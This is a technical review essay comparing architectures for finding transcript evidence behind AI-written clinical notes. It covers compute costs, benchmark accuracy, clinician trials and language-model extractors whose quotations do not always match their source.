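*DeFormer* (Cao, Trivedi and colleagues, 2020) processes the question and the passage separately through the first nine of BERT's twelve layers and jointly through the last three. On SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, it ran 3.2 times as fast as the original BERT and lost 1.4 points of F-score. The paper offers an explanation of why a network can combine the question and the passage so late. When each of 100 passages was paired with five different questions, the passage's vectors changed little from one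 question to the next in the lower layers and much more in the upper layers. Processing the passage without the question in the lower layers therefore loses little information about the passage.

The number of joint layers a system needs seems to depend on the material. *Efficient Document Re-Ranking for Transformers by Precomputing Term Representations* (MacAvaney, Nardini and colleagues, 2020) varied the number on two collections. With a single joint layer, ranking web pages was 42 times as fast, and the share of relevant pages among the top twenty fell only from 34.6% to 33.8%. On news articles, the same setting cut that share from 37.8% to 25.3%, which was worse than BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. A second joint layer raised it to 35.8%. MidFusion has one joint layer, and Mani and colleagues report no version with more, so it is unclear whether one is enough for clinical conversations.

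ColBERT, by contrast, does without joint layers. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, also keep a vector for every token, but they compare the two texts with a fixed formula. For each query token i, the system finds the source token j whose vector is most similar, and then it adds up these best matches:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

ColBERT's formula took 61 milliseconds to rank 1,000 passages, compared with 10.7 seconds for a cross-encoder of the same size, with similar accuracy. *Decoupled Transformer for Scalable Inference in Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) argues that the formula is too weak for harder tasks, such as locating an answer within a passage, and uses joint layers for them. Evidence extraction is closer to locating an answer than to ranking passages, which favors MidFusion's extra layer, but Mani and colleagues did not test ColBERT's formula on their data. More recently,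 *ColBERT-Zero* (2026) examines whether to pre-train ColBERT-style models.

### Counting the work

Suppose a transcript has 150 utterances, the note has 70 sentences, and the encoder has 24 layers. One unit of work is one input passing through one layer.

EarlyFusion encodes every pair of sentence and utterance, which takes 150 × 70 = 10,500 passes through the encoder, or 252,000 layer-passes. LateFusion encodes each utterance and each sentence once, which takes 220 passes, or 5,280 layer-passes. MidFusion makes the same 220 passes and then sends all 10,500 pairs through its one joint layer, for a total of 15,780 layer-passes. By this count, MidFusion does about a sixteenth of EarlyFusion's work and about three times LateFusion's.

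Seventy sentences is a long note. Mani and colleagues have about 400,000 training examples from 5,770 notes, or 69 per note, but Krishna, Khosla and colleagues counted an average of only 27 sentences. The saving shrinks with the number of queries:

| Queries on the same source | EarlyFusion | LateFusion | MidFusion | EarlyFusion ÷ MidFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,624 | 3,774 | 0.95 |
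| 5 | 18,000 | 3,720 | 4,470 | 4.0 |
| 27 | 97,200 | 4,248 | 8,298 | 11.7 |
| 70 | 252,000 | 5,280 | 15,780 | 16.0 |

For a single query, MidFusion is slightly more work than EarlyFusion. With Q queries, U utterances and L layers, the ratio in the last column is

1 ÷ (1/Q + 1/U + 1/L)

so it can never exceed the smallest of the three numbers. A deeper encoder would not help a reviewer who asks about only two sentences, and even an endless list of queries could not push the ratio past 24. The corresponding ratio for LateFusion lacks the 1/L term, and at 70 queries it is 48.

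Reviewers may ask for evidence far less often than once per sentence. One of the two clinicians who tried the system, which ran LateFusion, reported using it about 55 times. The instructions were to use it on 20 notes, which works out to fewer than three queries per note. At that rate, if the system ran only on request, MidFusion would do a little over 40% of EarlyFusion's work rather than a sixteenth.

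But the clinician still benefits from stored vectors, because the system can prepare them before the first click. It could encode the utterances during the visit, since the encoder processes each one separately. After that, a new query takes 24 layer-passes in LateFusion and 174 in MidFusion, compared with 3,600 for every query in EarlyFusion.

EarlyFusion could also avoid the wait if the system found the evidence for every sentence in the background, before the clinician opened the note. The company would need more computing for this slower design, but the evidence would appear instantly. The clinician would still have to wait after editing a sentence or selecting a different phrase. The clinician who made 55 queries changed some of them, and mentions two or three results that were slightly off until a longer query corrected them.

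### What the count ignores

Layer-passes are a crude measure because they treat every input as equally long. EarlyFusion's inputs contain both the query and the utterance, while a LateFusion input contains only one of them. If an utterance has 10 tokens and a note sentence has 12, EarlyFusion processes 22 tokens through 24 layers 10,500 times, or about 5.5 million token-layers. LateFusion needs about 56,000 and MidFusion about 287,000. EarlyFusion therefore does 99 times as much work as LateFusion and 19 times as much as MidFusion, so counting layer-passes understates the advantage of separate encoding. Attention widens the gap because its computation grows with the square of the input's length, though this matters less on short inputs. In the ranking model that MacAvaney and colleagues profiled, attention took about half of the running time, and nearly all the rest went to a step whose computation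 grows only in proportion to length.

Other omitted factors reduce the speed advantage of the designs that store vectors. In all three architectures, the LSTM has to read all 150 utterances again for every query. It is small, but it works through the sequence in order, so a GPU cannot process all the positions at once as it can in a transformer. This fixed time is a larger share of the total when the rest is fast.

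The system also has to fetch the stored vectors. Encoding the query and comparing the vectors took only 13 of ColBERT's 61 milliseconds. Khattab and Zaharia attribute the rest to collecting the stored vectors and moving them onto the GPU. Keeping the vectors on the GPU would avoid this delay, if it has enough memory.

The count also doesn't measure how well each design uses the hardware. EarlyFusion's 10,500 pairs are independent, so a GPU can process them in large batches, while encoding a single query alone leaves most of the GPU idle. Mani and colleagues measured speed-ups of four to six times, which is less than sixteen, though their test articles had much shorter summaries.

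### What the stored vectors take up

LateFusion stores one vector per utterance, and MidFusion stores one per token. Each vector in the 24-layer RoBERTa has 1,024 numbers, which take up about 2 kilobytes at two bytes each. For a visit whose transcript has 150 utterances and 2,000 tokens, LateFusion stores 0.3 megabytes and MidFusion stores 4.1 megabytes, about 13 times as much. For a million visits of this size, LateFusion would store 0.3 terabytes and MidFusion 4.1 terabytes.

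Search engines need much more storage. MacAvaney and colleagues estimated that the token vectors for a collection of 50 million web pages would fill 112 terabytes. They reduced this to about 2.8 terabytes by filtering out spam, training a small network to compress each vector from 768 numbers to 128, and storing the numbers less precisely. The compression caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on the web pages, but it made the rankings of the news articles much worse in most settings. Khattab and Zaharia lost only one point of accuracy when they cut ColBERT's storage from 286 gigabytes to 27.

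A tool for checking notes can mostly avoid the storage problem, because it needs a transcript's vectors only while someone is checking that note and can delete them afterwards. Deleting them also limits how long the company keeps data derived from a patient's conversation. Even permanent storage may be cheap compared with computing. Cao and colleagues priced a service that handles a million question-passage pairs a day. The original model cost $148.50 a month in GPU time, while DeFormer cost $61.70, including less than $5 to store the vectors.

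### Questions first, evidence second

Mani and colleagues train their models in two stages, first on question answering and then on evidence extraction. The 180,469 question-answering examples come from three public datasets: SQuAD, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one place), and BioASQ (which covers biomedicine). They convert the answers into sentence labels, so that the network learns to score each sentence of a passage as it will later score each utterance of a transcript. Only about one sentence in fifteen has a positive label. The second stage continues the training on summary sentences with marked evidence.

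Training on question answering first matters most when evidence data is scarce. The Wikipedia benchmark that Krishna and colleagues built has only 4,369 summary sentences for training. On it, starting with question answering raised MidFusion's F-score from 51.2 to 74.5, but EarlyFusion's only from 77.3 to 78.8. EarlyFusion probably gains less because it directly uses what RoBERTa learned in pretraining about how the words in one input relate to each other. MidFusion has to learn from its training examples how to compare two texts that the encoder has processed separately.

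Humeau and colleagues had found something similar in their work on dialogue. They trained one encoder on Wikipedia and books and another on a similar amount of Reddit conversation, then adapted both to choose the next line of a chat. The Reddit encoder did better in all the designs they compared. The Wikipedia encoder matched the original BERT, so the gain probably came from the kind of text rather than another detail of their training.

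Mani and colleagues give a second reason for relying on questions. Companies often replace the language model that writes their notes, and the new model may write differently. They say that marking new evidence after each replacement would be impractical. The Wikipedia benchmark suggests that a small amount of marked evidence might be enough. Krishna and colleagues trained an extractor on 765 annotated documents and reached an F-score of 77.7. With 5% of those documents, or about 38, they reached 70.9. The entire benchmark of 1,988 documents cost about $6,000.

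But good annotators were hard to find. Of the 174 people who took the qualifying test, 28 passed, and Krishna and colleagues eventually kept only three for the remaining work. Clinical notes would also require annotators with medical training and permission to read patients' conversations.

### Synthetic questions and synthetic evidence

The public collections contain little medical text, so Mani and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They told it to write challenging questions whose answers were exact quotations from the article, and to word each question differently from its answer. For example, one question was about how a study paired its subjects with the control group, and the answer was "matched with controls based on age, gender, and race". The question uses "paired" instead of "matched", so a system has to know that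 the two words mean much the same thing.

They also asked GPT-4 for statements paired with their evidence, which was what they really wanted. The prompt was almost the same, including the instruction to change the wording, but GPT-4 often copied the passage anyway. One article reports that a type of immune cell was "increased in patients with co-existing asthma", and GPT-4's statement repeats those words exactly. Other pairs were wrong. A statement about which cells characterise "Cluster Y" came with a sentence that mentions neither the cluster nor those cells. Several rounds of prompt changes did not solve the problem.

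The form of the task may explain the difference. A statement can repeat its evidence word for word and still be true, but a question has to leave out its answer, so GPT-4 could not write one by copying the whole answer sentence.

Copied pairs make poor training material because a network can solve them by matching words. Real notes rephrase the conversation heavily, so a network that had learned to match words would miss much of the evidence. In the collection that Krishna, Khosla and colleagues describe, 24% of the words in an average note and 68% of its two-word sequences never occur in the conversation.

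An experiment on the Wikipedia benchmark shows how much this can matter. Krishna and colleagues trained an extractor on automatic labels, which marked the source sentence with the most word overlap as the evidence for each summary sentence. Its F-score was 40.9, compared with 70.9 for the same model trained on human labels for about 38 documents. Labels based on shared names and other entities gave 47.0. These labels were faulty as well as easy, since they allowed only one source sentence per summary sentence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of copied wording.

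Mani and colleagues rejected the synthetic evidence pairs after reading them and do not report training a model on them, so it is unknown how much worse the pairs would have made the extractor. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably be more reliable at following the instruction to change the wording.

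## What the faster architectures gave up in accuracy

MidFusion and LateFusion are faster than EarlyFusion but less accurate, and the accuracy gap varies greatly. LateFusion's F-score was 40 points below EarlyFusion's on a small public benchmark of Wikipedia articles, but about four points below on a large private collection of medical visits. Mani and colleagues, who published both results in November 2024, used an encoder from 2019. A newer encoder would probably raise all the scores, but the faster designs would still have to encode the source before the query arrives.

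### The Wikipedia benchmark

Krishna and colleagues built the Unified Summarization Benchmark (USB) from 1,988 Wikipedia articles, about three quarters of them biographies. They treated the overview at the top of each article as a summary and the rest as its source. Overviews often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, so annotators looked for evidence for each sentence and deleted or corrected anything the source did not support, removing about 22% of the words. Only one person annotated each article, but the team then trained a model to spot statements that still lacked evidence and sent the most doubtful 20% of sentences back to be checked again.

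After this editing, nearly every remaining summary sentence should be true to its source. The benchmark therefore measures how well a system finds evidence for correct statements, but reviewers most need help with incorrect ones. The annotation software also highlighted names and other entities that appeared in both the summary sentence and the source. This may have steered annotators towards evidence that shares words with the summary and is therefore easier for a machine to find.

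Mani and colleagues trained their models on 4,369 of these summary sentences and tested them on 4,637. They compared the results with those of models that Krishna and colleagues had trained. One of these, RoBERTa-Large, scores each pair of summary sentence and source sentence separately, much like EarlyFusion without the LSTM. T5-Large and Flan-T5-Large take in the whole article with the summary sentence and write "Yes" or "No" for each source sentence. These are the F-scores:

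| Model | Evidence training only | Question answering first |
|---|---|---|
| EarlyFusion | 77.32 | 78.80 |
| MidFusion | 51.21 | 74.50 |
| LateFusion | 36.80 | 53.06 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 77.71 | – |
| T5-Large | 77.22 | – |
| RoBERTa-Large | 71.01 | – |

EarlyFusion scored six points higher than RoBERTa-Large with the same encoder, even without the question-answering stage. The LSTM probably accounts for much of the difference, though the two teams may also have trained their models differently.

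MidFusion was competitive only with the question-answering stage, which took it from 20 points below RoBERTa-Large to three and a half points above. LateFusion gained 16 points from the same training but still did badly, at 53.06. Krishna and colleagues got about the same score (53.8) from Flan-T5-Large when they trained it on labels from an automatic alignment program instead of human labels. All of these models did better than GPT-3.5, which scored 26.78 with a few examples in its prompt and no further training.

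### The accuracy gain and the speed-up

In their abstract, Mani and colleagues report a 1.4% improvement on the previous best F-score and a fourfold reduction in latency. No single model achieved both. The improvement belongs to EarlyFusion, the slow design, after question-answering training:

78.80 ÷ 77.71 = 1.014

The speed-up belongs to MidFusion, whose best F-score is 4.1% below that of Flan-T5-Large and 5.5% below EarlyFusion's.

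Even the 1.4% depends on which earlier models are included. Mani and colleagues leave out Flan-T5-XL, a larger model that Krishna and colleagues also trained, which reached 79.23. EarlyFusion was therefore the most accurate of the smaller models but not the most accurate overall. It still did well for its size, since RoBERTa-Large has 355 million parameters and Flan-T5-Large has 770 million.

The paper's fourfold reduction in latency is relative to a RoBERTa-Large baseline. Elsewhere, Mani and colleagues describe MidFusion as 5.8 times faster while staying within 5% on F-score, but they do not name the comparison model. The 5% figure would fit a comparison with Flan-T5-Large better than one with EarlyFusion's best version. They also do not specify the hardware or batch size, either of which could change the result.

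The paper is also inconsistent about whether MidFusion beat the previous best. It did, according to the caption of a chart plotting F-score against throughput. But in the results table, MidFusion beats RoBERTa-Large and loses to T5-Large and Flan-T5-Large. Mani and colleagues label all three of those models as state of the art, so the caption is correct only if it refers to RoBERTa-Large.

Both speed figures are close to what the idealised count of layer-passes would give. The 4,637 test sentences come from roughly 840 articles, so each article has about 5.5 queries. With 24 layers and an assumed 100 sentences per article, MidFusion should do less work than EarlyFusion by a factor of

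1 ÷ (1/5.5 + 1/100 + 1/24) ≈ 4.3

Counting tokens instead gives about 7.3, if the query and source sentences are equally long. The saving could be larger for clinical notes, which have many more sentences than Wikipedia overviews, but Mani and colleagues published no timings on their medical data.

By the same count, LateFusion gains little on short summaries. It would do 5.2 times less work than EarlyFusion but only about a fifth less than MidFusion, and its best F-score is 21 points lower than MidFusion's. LateFusion makes more sense when each source has dozens of queries and there is enough training data to narrow the accuracy gap.

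### Articles unlike the training data

The benchmark's main results come from models that trained on mostly the same kinds of article as those in the test. Mani and colleagues also trained MidFusion on biographies alone and tested it on each kind of article separately. Krishna and colleagues had run a similar experiment with Flan-T5-Large, training it on biographies and testing it on three other kinds:

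| Test articles | MidFusion | MidFusion, question answering first | Flan-T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 52.15 | 68.08 | – |
| Companies | 35.10 | 50.39 | 68.03 |
| Disasters | 31.82 | 42.13 | 65.41 |
| Landmarks | 34.84 | 51.01 | – |
| Newspapers | 36.12 | 52.54 | – |
| Schools | 40.75 | 48.89 | 67.92 |

Question-answering training improved MidFusion's results by 8 to 16 points on every kind of article. But MidFusion trailed Flan-T5-Large by 18 to 23 points on unfamiliar articles, compared with only three points in the main comparison. The two teams may have used different test articles for disasters and schools, though this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Mani and colleagues did not test EarlyFusion this way, so it is unclear whether the larger gap comes mainly from the late contact between query and source or from their other choices.

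The gap between MidFusion's two scores is hard to explain. It reached 68.08 on biographies after training on biographies, but 74.50 on the whole benchmark after training on all the available data. The full training set adds only 629 sentences, and nearly four fifths of the test sentences come from biographies. Perhaps scores vary by several points between training runs, but Mani and colleagues give a single figure for each model, so readers cannot check.

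### Results on medical visits

The medical collection of 6,862 visits supplies roughly 90 times as many training examples as the benchmark. For this collection, Mani and colleagues used the smaller, 12-layer RoBERTa. They calculated precision and recall over characters instead of sentences, using 10,000 test examples, and had people judge 250 examples to measure human agreement. None of the models in the table below were first trained on question answering. The F-scores are calculated from the published precision and recall.

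| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword matching | 63.0 | 39.0 | 48.2 | 65.0% |
| Dual encoder, whole transcript | 79.0 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 83.0% |
| LateFusion, start and end points | 74.4 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 85.0% |
| LateFusion | 75.6 | 80.3 | 77.9 | 90.0% |
| MidFusion | 76.4 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 94.0% |
| EarlyFusion | 81.3 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 96.4% |

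Keyword matching missed 61% of the text that annotators had marked, as expected when notes reword the conversation so heavily. People still found its results satisfactory in 65% of cases, a useful baseline for judging the other figures.

The three designs are much closer in accuracy on the medical data than on Wikipedia. Mani and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of training data. Question-answering training also narrowed the gaps on the benchmark, which supports their explanation. But the two experiments also differ in encoder size, kind of text and unit of scoring. Training the same models on smaller portions of the medical data would have isolated the effect of the amount of data, but Mani and colleagues do not report doing this.

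EarlyFusion's advantage over MidFusion is mostly in precision. For every 100 characters that annotators marked, these figures imply roughly the following, if precision and recall pool all the examples:

| Model | Marked characters shown | Marked characters missed | Other characters shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyFusion | 83 | 17 | 19 |
| MidFusion | 82 | 18 | 25 |
| LateFusion | 80 | 20 | 26 |

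A reviewer who uses MidFusion instead of EarlyFusion reads a little more irrelevant text but misses hardly any more evidence. Irrelevant text is an easier mistake to fix than missed evidence.

Conditions in a clinic may be harder than in this test. According to Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, who describe what is apparently the same collection, trained annotators wrote the notes and people transcribed the recordings. In practice, the extractors would work with AI-written notes, some of which contain errors, and usually with automatic transcripts, which also contain errors. The visits were all to cardiologists, family doctors or internists. Given how much MidFusion's scores fell on unfamiliar Wikipedia articles, its accuracy in other specialties, such as psychiatry, is uncertain.

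### What 250 judgements can show

Human agreement is the measure closest to what a reviewer wants, but it comes from only 250 examples. If p is the share that people found satisfactory and n is the number of examples, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For LateFusion this is √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 250), or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction:

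| Model | Human agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LateFusion | 90.0% | 86.3% to 93.7% |
| MidFusion | 94.0% | 91.1% to 96.9% |
| EarlyFusion | 96.4% | 94.1% to 98.7% |

EarlyFusion scores 2.4 points higher than MidFusion, a difference of six examples out of 250. If each model was tested on different examples, the interval for this difference runs from −1.3 to 6.1 points, so chance could explain it. The four-point difference between MidFusion and LateFusion also falls just short of statistical significance. Only the 6.4-point difference between EarlyFusion and LateFusion is statistically significant, with an interval from 2.0 to 10.8 points.

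If people judged the same 250 examples for every model, the comparison could be more sensitive, because only the examples on which two models differ would matter. Suppose EarlyFusion succeeded on six examples where MidFusion failed, and MidFusion never succeeded where EarlyFusion failed. If the models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. For a seven-to-one split, the figure would be 7%. Mani and colleagues do not publish the actual splits.

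Several of the published percentages are also impossible with one yes-or-no judgement on each of 250 examples, since 65%, for instance, would be 162.5 examples. Perhaps some examples had two judges, or some results counted as half satisfactory. Either would change the intervals somewhat, but the sample would still be small. Precision and recall are more reliable because they come from 40 times as many examples, and they rank the three designs in the same order.

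### Incomplete and scrambled queries

Mani and colleagues repeated the test with altered queries. They dropped some words at random, reordered others, and included queries longer than those typical of the data. Abridge helped them choose changes that resembled the noise in real hospital systems.

| Model | Recall, original | Recall, altered | Human agreement, original | Human agreement, altered |
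|---|---|---|---|---|
| LateFusion | 80.3 | 67.1 | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| MidFusion | 82.2 | 72.0 | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| EarlyFusion | 83.2 | 73.6 | 96.4% | 84.8% |

MidFusion's results were unsatisfactory about one time in 17 with the original queries and one time in five with altered queries. EarlyFusion's rate rose from about one in 28 to one in seven. Both increases are far larger than the sampling error. EarlyFusion, which compares the query and the source earliest, still did best, but it was less accurate on altered queries than LateFusion was on the original ones.

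The altered queries may be closer to everyday use than the originals. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that users of the current product can highlight any text in the note to see the matching part of the transcript. A user who highlights half a sentence or an entire paragraph gives the extractor a query unlike the single sentences it trained on.

Mani and colleagues tried three ways of making MidFusion more robust:

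| MidFusion training | Recall, altered | Human agreement, original | Human agreement, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence only | 72.0 | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| General questions first | 71.7 | 95.4% | 81.4% |
| General questions first, some altered queries in training | 75.1 | 95.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4's medical questions first | 81.1 | 95.0% | 82.8% |

The paper concludes that preparation with GPT-4's questions about medical articles worked significantly better than the other two kinds. Recall on altered queries supports this conclusion, rising by nine points, but human agreement does not, because the differences between the three kinds of preparation are too small to distinguish from chance. Altering the queries in 10% of the medical training examples did at least as well on that measure and requires no new data.

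With GPT-4's questions, MidFusion's F-score on altered queries was 76.7, and EarlyFusion's was 74.4. The comparison favors MidFusion because Mani and colleagues report no EarlyFusion model with the same preparation on the medical data. On Wikipedia, EarlyFusion gained 1.5 points from question-answering training, so extra training might close most of the 2.3-point gap, though they have not shown that it does.

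### Why people rate the spans more highly

MidFusion found 82% of the marked text, yet people were satisfied with 94% of its results. This is partly because recall is the percentage of marked characters the system found, while human agreement is the percentage of examples that satisfied people. If a system always omitted the last fifth of the marked passage, and that fifth was always small talk, its recall would be 80% but every reviewer would be satisfied.

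Alternative evidence also lowers the span scores. In the Trulicity example, the model's passage shares no text with the one the annotators marked, so its precision and recall are both zero, although Mani and colleagues consider the choice reasonable. If one result in ten were like this and the others were perfect, precision and recall would be about 90% and human agreement would be 100%.

But the same example also suggests that human raters can be too lenient. The model's passage supports the lower dose, but only the marked one makes clear that staying on it depends on how the patient feels. A reviewer who saw only the model's passage might approve the sentence without checking that condition or learning that the doctor had also suggested alternating doses.

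To judge whether evidence is complete, a person needs to know what else is in the transcript. Mani and colleagues asked their judges to consider conciseness and coverage, but do not report whether the judges read the full conversation or knew which model had produced each result. The usefulness of the spans probably lies between the two measures, because precision and recall penalise good alternatives, while human judges may overlook missing evidence.

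### Two clinicians try the tool

Two clinicians, in Pittsburgh and Philadelphia, tried the LateFusion version of the extractor, the least accurate of the three designs, although Mani and colleagues recommend MidFusion. Each clinician was to check 40 AI-written notes, using the tool on a random 20 and their usual method on the rest.

The Pittsburgh clinician, a lung and critical care specialist, estimated a cut from five minutes to one and thought that the tool found appropriate evidence more than 75% of the time. Without the tool, this clinician tended to skim the note and search the transcript for keywords. The Philadelphia clinician estimated a saving of one to two minutes, almost half the usual time, and found two or three results slightly wrong in about 55 queries, a success rate of about 95%. LateFusion's 90% human agreement in the formal test falls between the two clinicians' impressions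 of accuracy.

The one-minute review seems too short for a full check. The notes that Krishna, Khosla and colleagues describe average 320 words, which would take about 80 seconds to read once at 238 words a minute, without looking at any evidence. The AI-written notes may have been shorter, the clinician may have checked only the most important lines, or the one-minute estimate could be too low. Mani and colleagues report no measured times, and both clinicians knew when they were using the tool.

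It is also unclear from the published comments whether the clinicians caught more errors with the tool. They were asked whether it had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but neither answered this in the published comments. The Pittsburgh clinician reported being more likely to review a note comprehensively with the tool, which might lead to more errors caught. But the Philadelphia clinician valued reading three to seven lines instead of the whole transcript, and someone who reads only those lines is less likely to notice that the note has left something out.

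Counting errors in this trial would have shown little anyway. Asgari and colleagues found 0.42 unsupported sentences per note, and at that rate 20 notes would contain about eight. If a clinician caught four of eight without the tool and six of eight with it, the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone else would also have had to check all the notes carefully to establish how many errors they contained.

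Abridge has since made this kind of tool, called Linked Evidence, available to every user. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* (2025) reports accuracy for a separate model that detects unsupported statements, but not for the evidence links.

The closest thing to a larger trial tested Abridge's entire product. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes its use by 66 practitioners in outpatient clinics at the University of Wisconsin. With the most extreme 0.5% of observations excluded, the product reduced time spent on notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (95% confidence interval 15 to 26 minutes).

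They report no separate test of the evidence links, but their figures allow a rough check of the clinicians' estimates. The practitioners saw a median of 50 patients a week and typically used the product for 71% of their notes, or about seven notes a day in a five-day week. If the links saved four minutes on each note, they would save 28 minutes a day, which is more than the whole product saved. The product without its links would then have made note-writing slower. That is possible, given how long reviewing a draft can take, but the Philadelphia clinician's estimate of one to two minutes fits the result better.

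## Small extractors compared with large language models

In 2024, GPT-3.5-turbo had an F-score of only 26.78 on the Wikipedia benchmark, so companies had little reason to use a language model to extract evidence spans. Language models have since improved greatly and now beat many small extractors without training on the task. Small extractors still do well when they have thousands of suitable training examples, which a language model can now supply.

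### A comparison on research papers

In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (May 2026) tested both kinds of extractor on a system that answers questions about language technology. The system displays exact passages from the ACL Anthology, a library of about 120,000 research papers, instead of writing an answer. Its queries are search phrases rather than summary sentences, but the extractor's job is much the same.

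The test has 20 queries, each with five passages from a search engine. The researchers marked the evidence themselves, finding 78 spans in 47 of the 100 passages and none in the other 53. The amount of evidence per passage varied widely. For one query, they marked a single sentence in a 4,700-character passage and about three quarters of another passage.

Four language models received written instructions but no training. Three of them also ran with a longer prompt, which asked for whole passages, including sentences that introduce or interpret the evidence. The small models were Provence and Zilliz Semantic Highlight, two public tools that pick out the relevant parts of retrieved text, and two models that Recski and colleagues trained. One of these two specialises in ACL papers, and the other also learned from business documents and the output of software tools. Precision and recall count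 words:

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F-score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 | 1.04 |
| Mistral Small | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small, longer prompt | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 42.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen 3.6, longer prompt | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 | 1.20 |
| Nemotron | 34.1 | 50.9 | 40.9 | 0.38 |
| Nemotron, longer prompt | 30.2 | 62.7 | 40.7 | 0.54 |
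| Provence | 27.6 | 45.7 | 34.4 | 2.40 |
| Zilliz Semantic Highlight | 47.0 | 22.1 | 30.1 | 1.04 |
| Trained general model | 63.0 | 36.6 | 46.3 | 0.40 |
| Trained ACL model | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 0.47 |

The ACL model ranked first with 150 million parameters. Qwen has 35 billion, about 230 times as many, and Nemotron has 120 billion. But two other small extractors, Provence and Zilliz, did worse than every language model, so a small extractor needs training that suits the task.

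The ACL model's five-point lead is less certain than it looks. Recski and colleagues tried four selection thresholds on the same 100 passages and reported the best, 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's F-score is 49.3, almost the same as GLM-5's. The test also used only 20 queries, and the researchers did not measure how often two annotators agreed.

Much of the ACL model's advantage comes from selecting nothing when a passage is irrelevant. It left 60 of the 100 passages unmarked, while Mistral with the longer prompt left only 35. This is useful in a search engine, where many results are irrelevant. A reviewer checking a summary may prefer the opposite balance, because missing evidence takes longer to fix than irrelevant text. The F₂ score gives recall more weight:

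F₂ = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

By this measure, Mistral with the longer prompt scores 59.5 and the ACL model scores 48.4, behind five of the seven language-model set-ups.

### How a score for each word becomes a span

The trained models use ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts about 8,000 tokens at a time, enough for the transcript of a typical visit. It reads the query and the passage together and gives every token in the passage a score between 0 and 1. The software then joins neighbouring tokens that score above the threshold into spans.

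Suppose the query is "switch to paracetamol" and the model gives the words of utterance 9 from the ibuprofen visit these scores:

| Then | stop | the | ibuprofen | and | take | paracetamol | instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the software finds two spans, "stop the ibuprofen" and "take paracetamol instead". It merges spans at most 20 characters apart, so the reviewer sees "stop the ibuprofen and take paracetamol instead". It also discards spans shorter than 10 characters, because the model sometimes marks stray words around the real evidence.

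A span of this kind is a pair of positions in the source, so the software always displays the source's own words. But like other cross-encoders, the model must process the source again for every query.

Recski and colleagues created the training labels by having Qwen, with the longer prompt, mark evidence in passages from 2,000 papers. They filtered the results and trained the small model on about 21,000 examples. The small model then scored 53.6, compared with 46.7 for Qwen with the longer prompt. Perhaps this is because about half of the training examples had no evidence, which would have trained the model to mark nothing in irrelevant passages.

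### Quotations that are not in the source

A language model normally generates evidence token by token, with no guarantee that the result matches the source. It may tidy the grammar, join two sentences or invent a line.

In October 2026, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, measured how often this happens. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from 2,000 climate papers and supply the supporting text for each one. A program called RapidFuzz then compared each quotation with the text of the paper and scored the similarity from 0 to 100%. These are the shares of quotations that fell below the required similarity:

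| Similarity required | All quotations | Without tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Most of the mismatches involve tables and figures. Gemini read the original PDFs, while the comparison used text from a separate conversion program. The two often rendered a table differently, so some of the mismatched quotations may be accurate. On ordinary prose, about one quotation in 70 failed to match at the strictest setting.

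But the test is too lenient to show that the rest are verbatim. The prompt told Gemini to replace words such as "it" or "this model" with the full name, so even a quotation that followed the instructions could differ from the source. A loose match can also hide a serious change. If the source has "Take two 500 mg tablets four times a day" and the quotation has "50 mg", the texts differ by one character out of 79 in total. RapidFuzz's basic formula gives

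1 − 1/79 ≈ 98.7%

and the tenfold error in the dose passes easily. A safer design would use the approximate match only to find the passage, then display the source's wording.

Gemini's extraction cost about $400 for the 2,000 papers, while string matching took minutes on an ordinary processor and cost almost nothing. String matching also catches errors that a second language model may miss. It removed 1,014 facts that had passed an earlier filter, 835 of which Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged correct. Flash compared each fact with the quoted paragraph, not with the paper, so an invented quotation could pass if it agreed with the fact.

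Another remedy is to number the source sentences and ask the model for numbers instead of text. Software looks up each number and displays the sentence, and it can reject a number that matches no sentence. The model can still choose the wrong sentence, and the reviewer has to read a whole sentence even when only three words matter. A system can also avoid generated quotations by reading source positions from a model's attention.

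Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, extended the idea to entire answers. Their system selects sentences from a patient's record, a language model writes a template with gaps, and software fills the gaps with the exact sentences. The template can still be misleading, as in their example, where one of the three sentences under a heading about the reasons for an emergency operation describes how well the wound is healing. The contest they entered limited answers to 75 words, so a language model often had to shorten the result, which was then no longer verbatim.

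### Evidence sentences in medical benchmarks

*TRACSUM* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from 500 abstracts of melanoma trials. A system has to summarise seven aspects of each trial, such as the drug and its side effects, and cite by number the sentences it used. Mistral Large drafted the reference summaries and citations, and annotators revised about a fifth of them.

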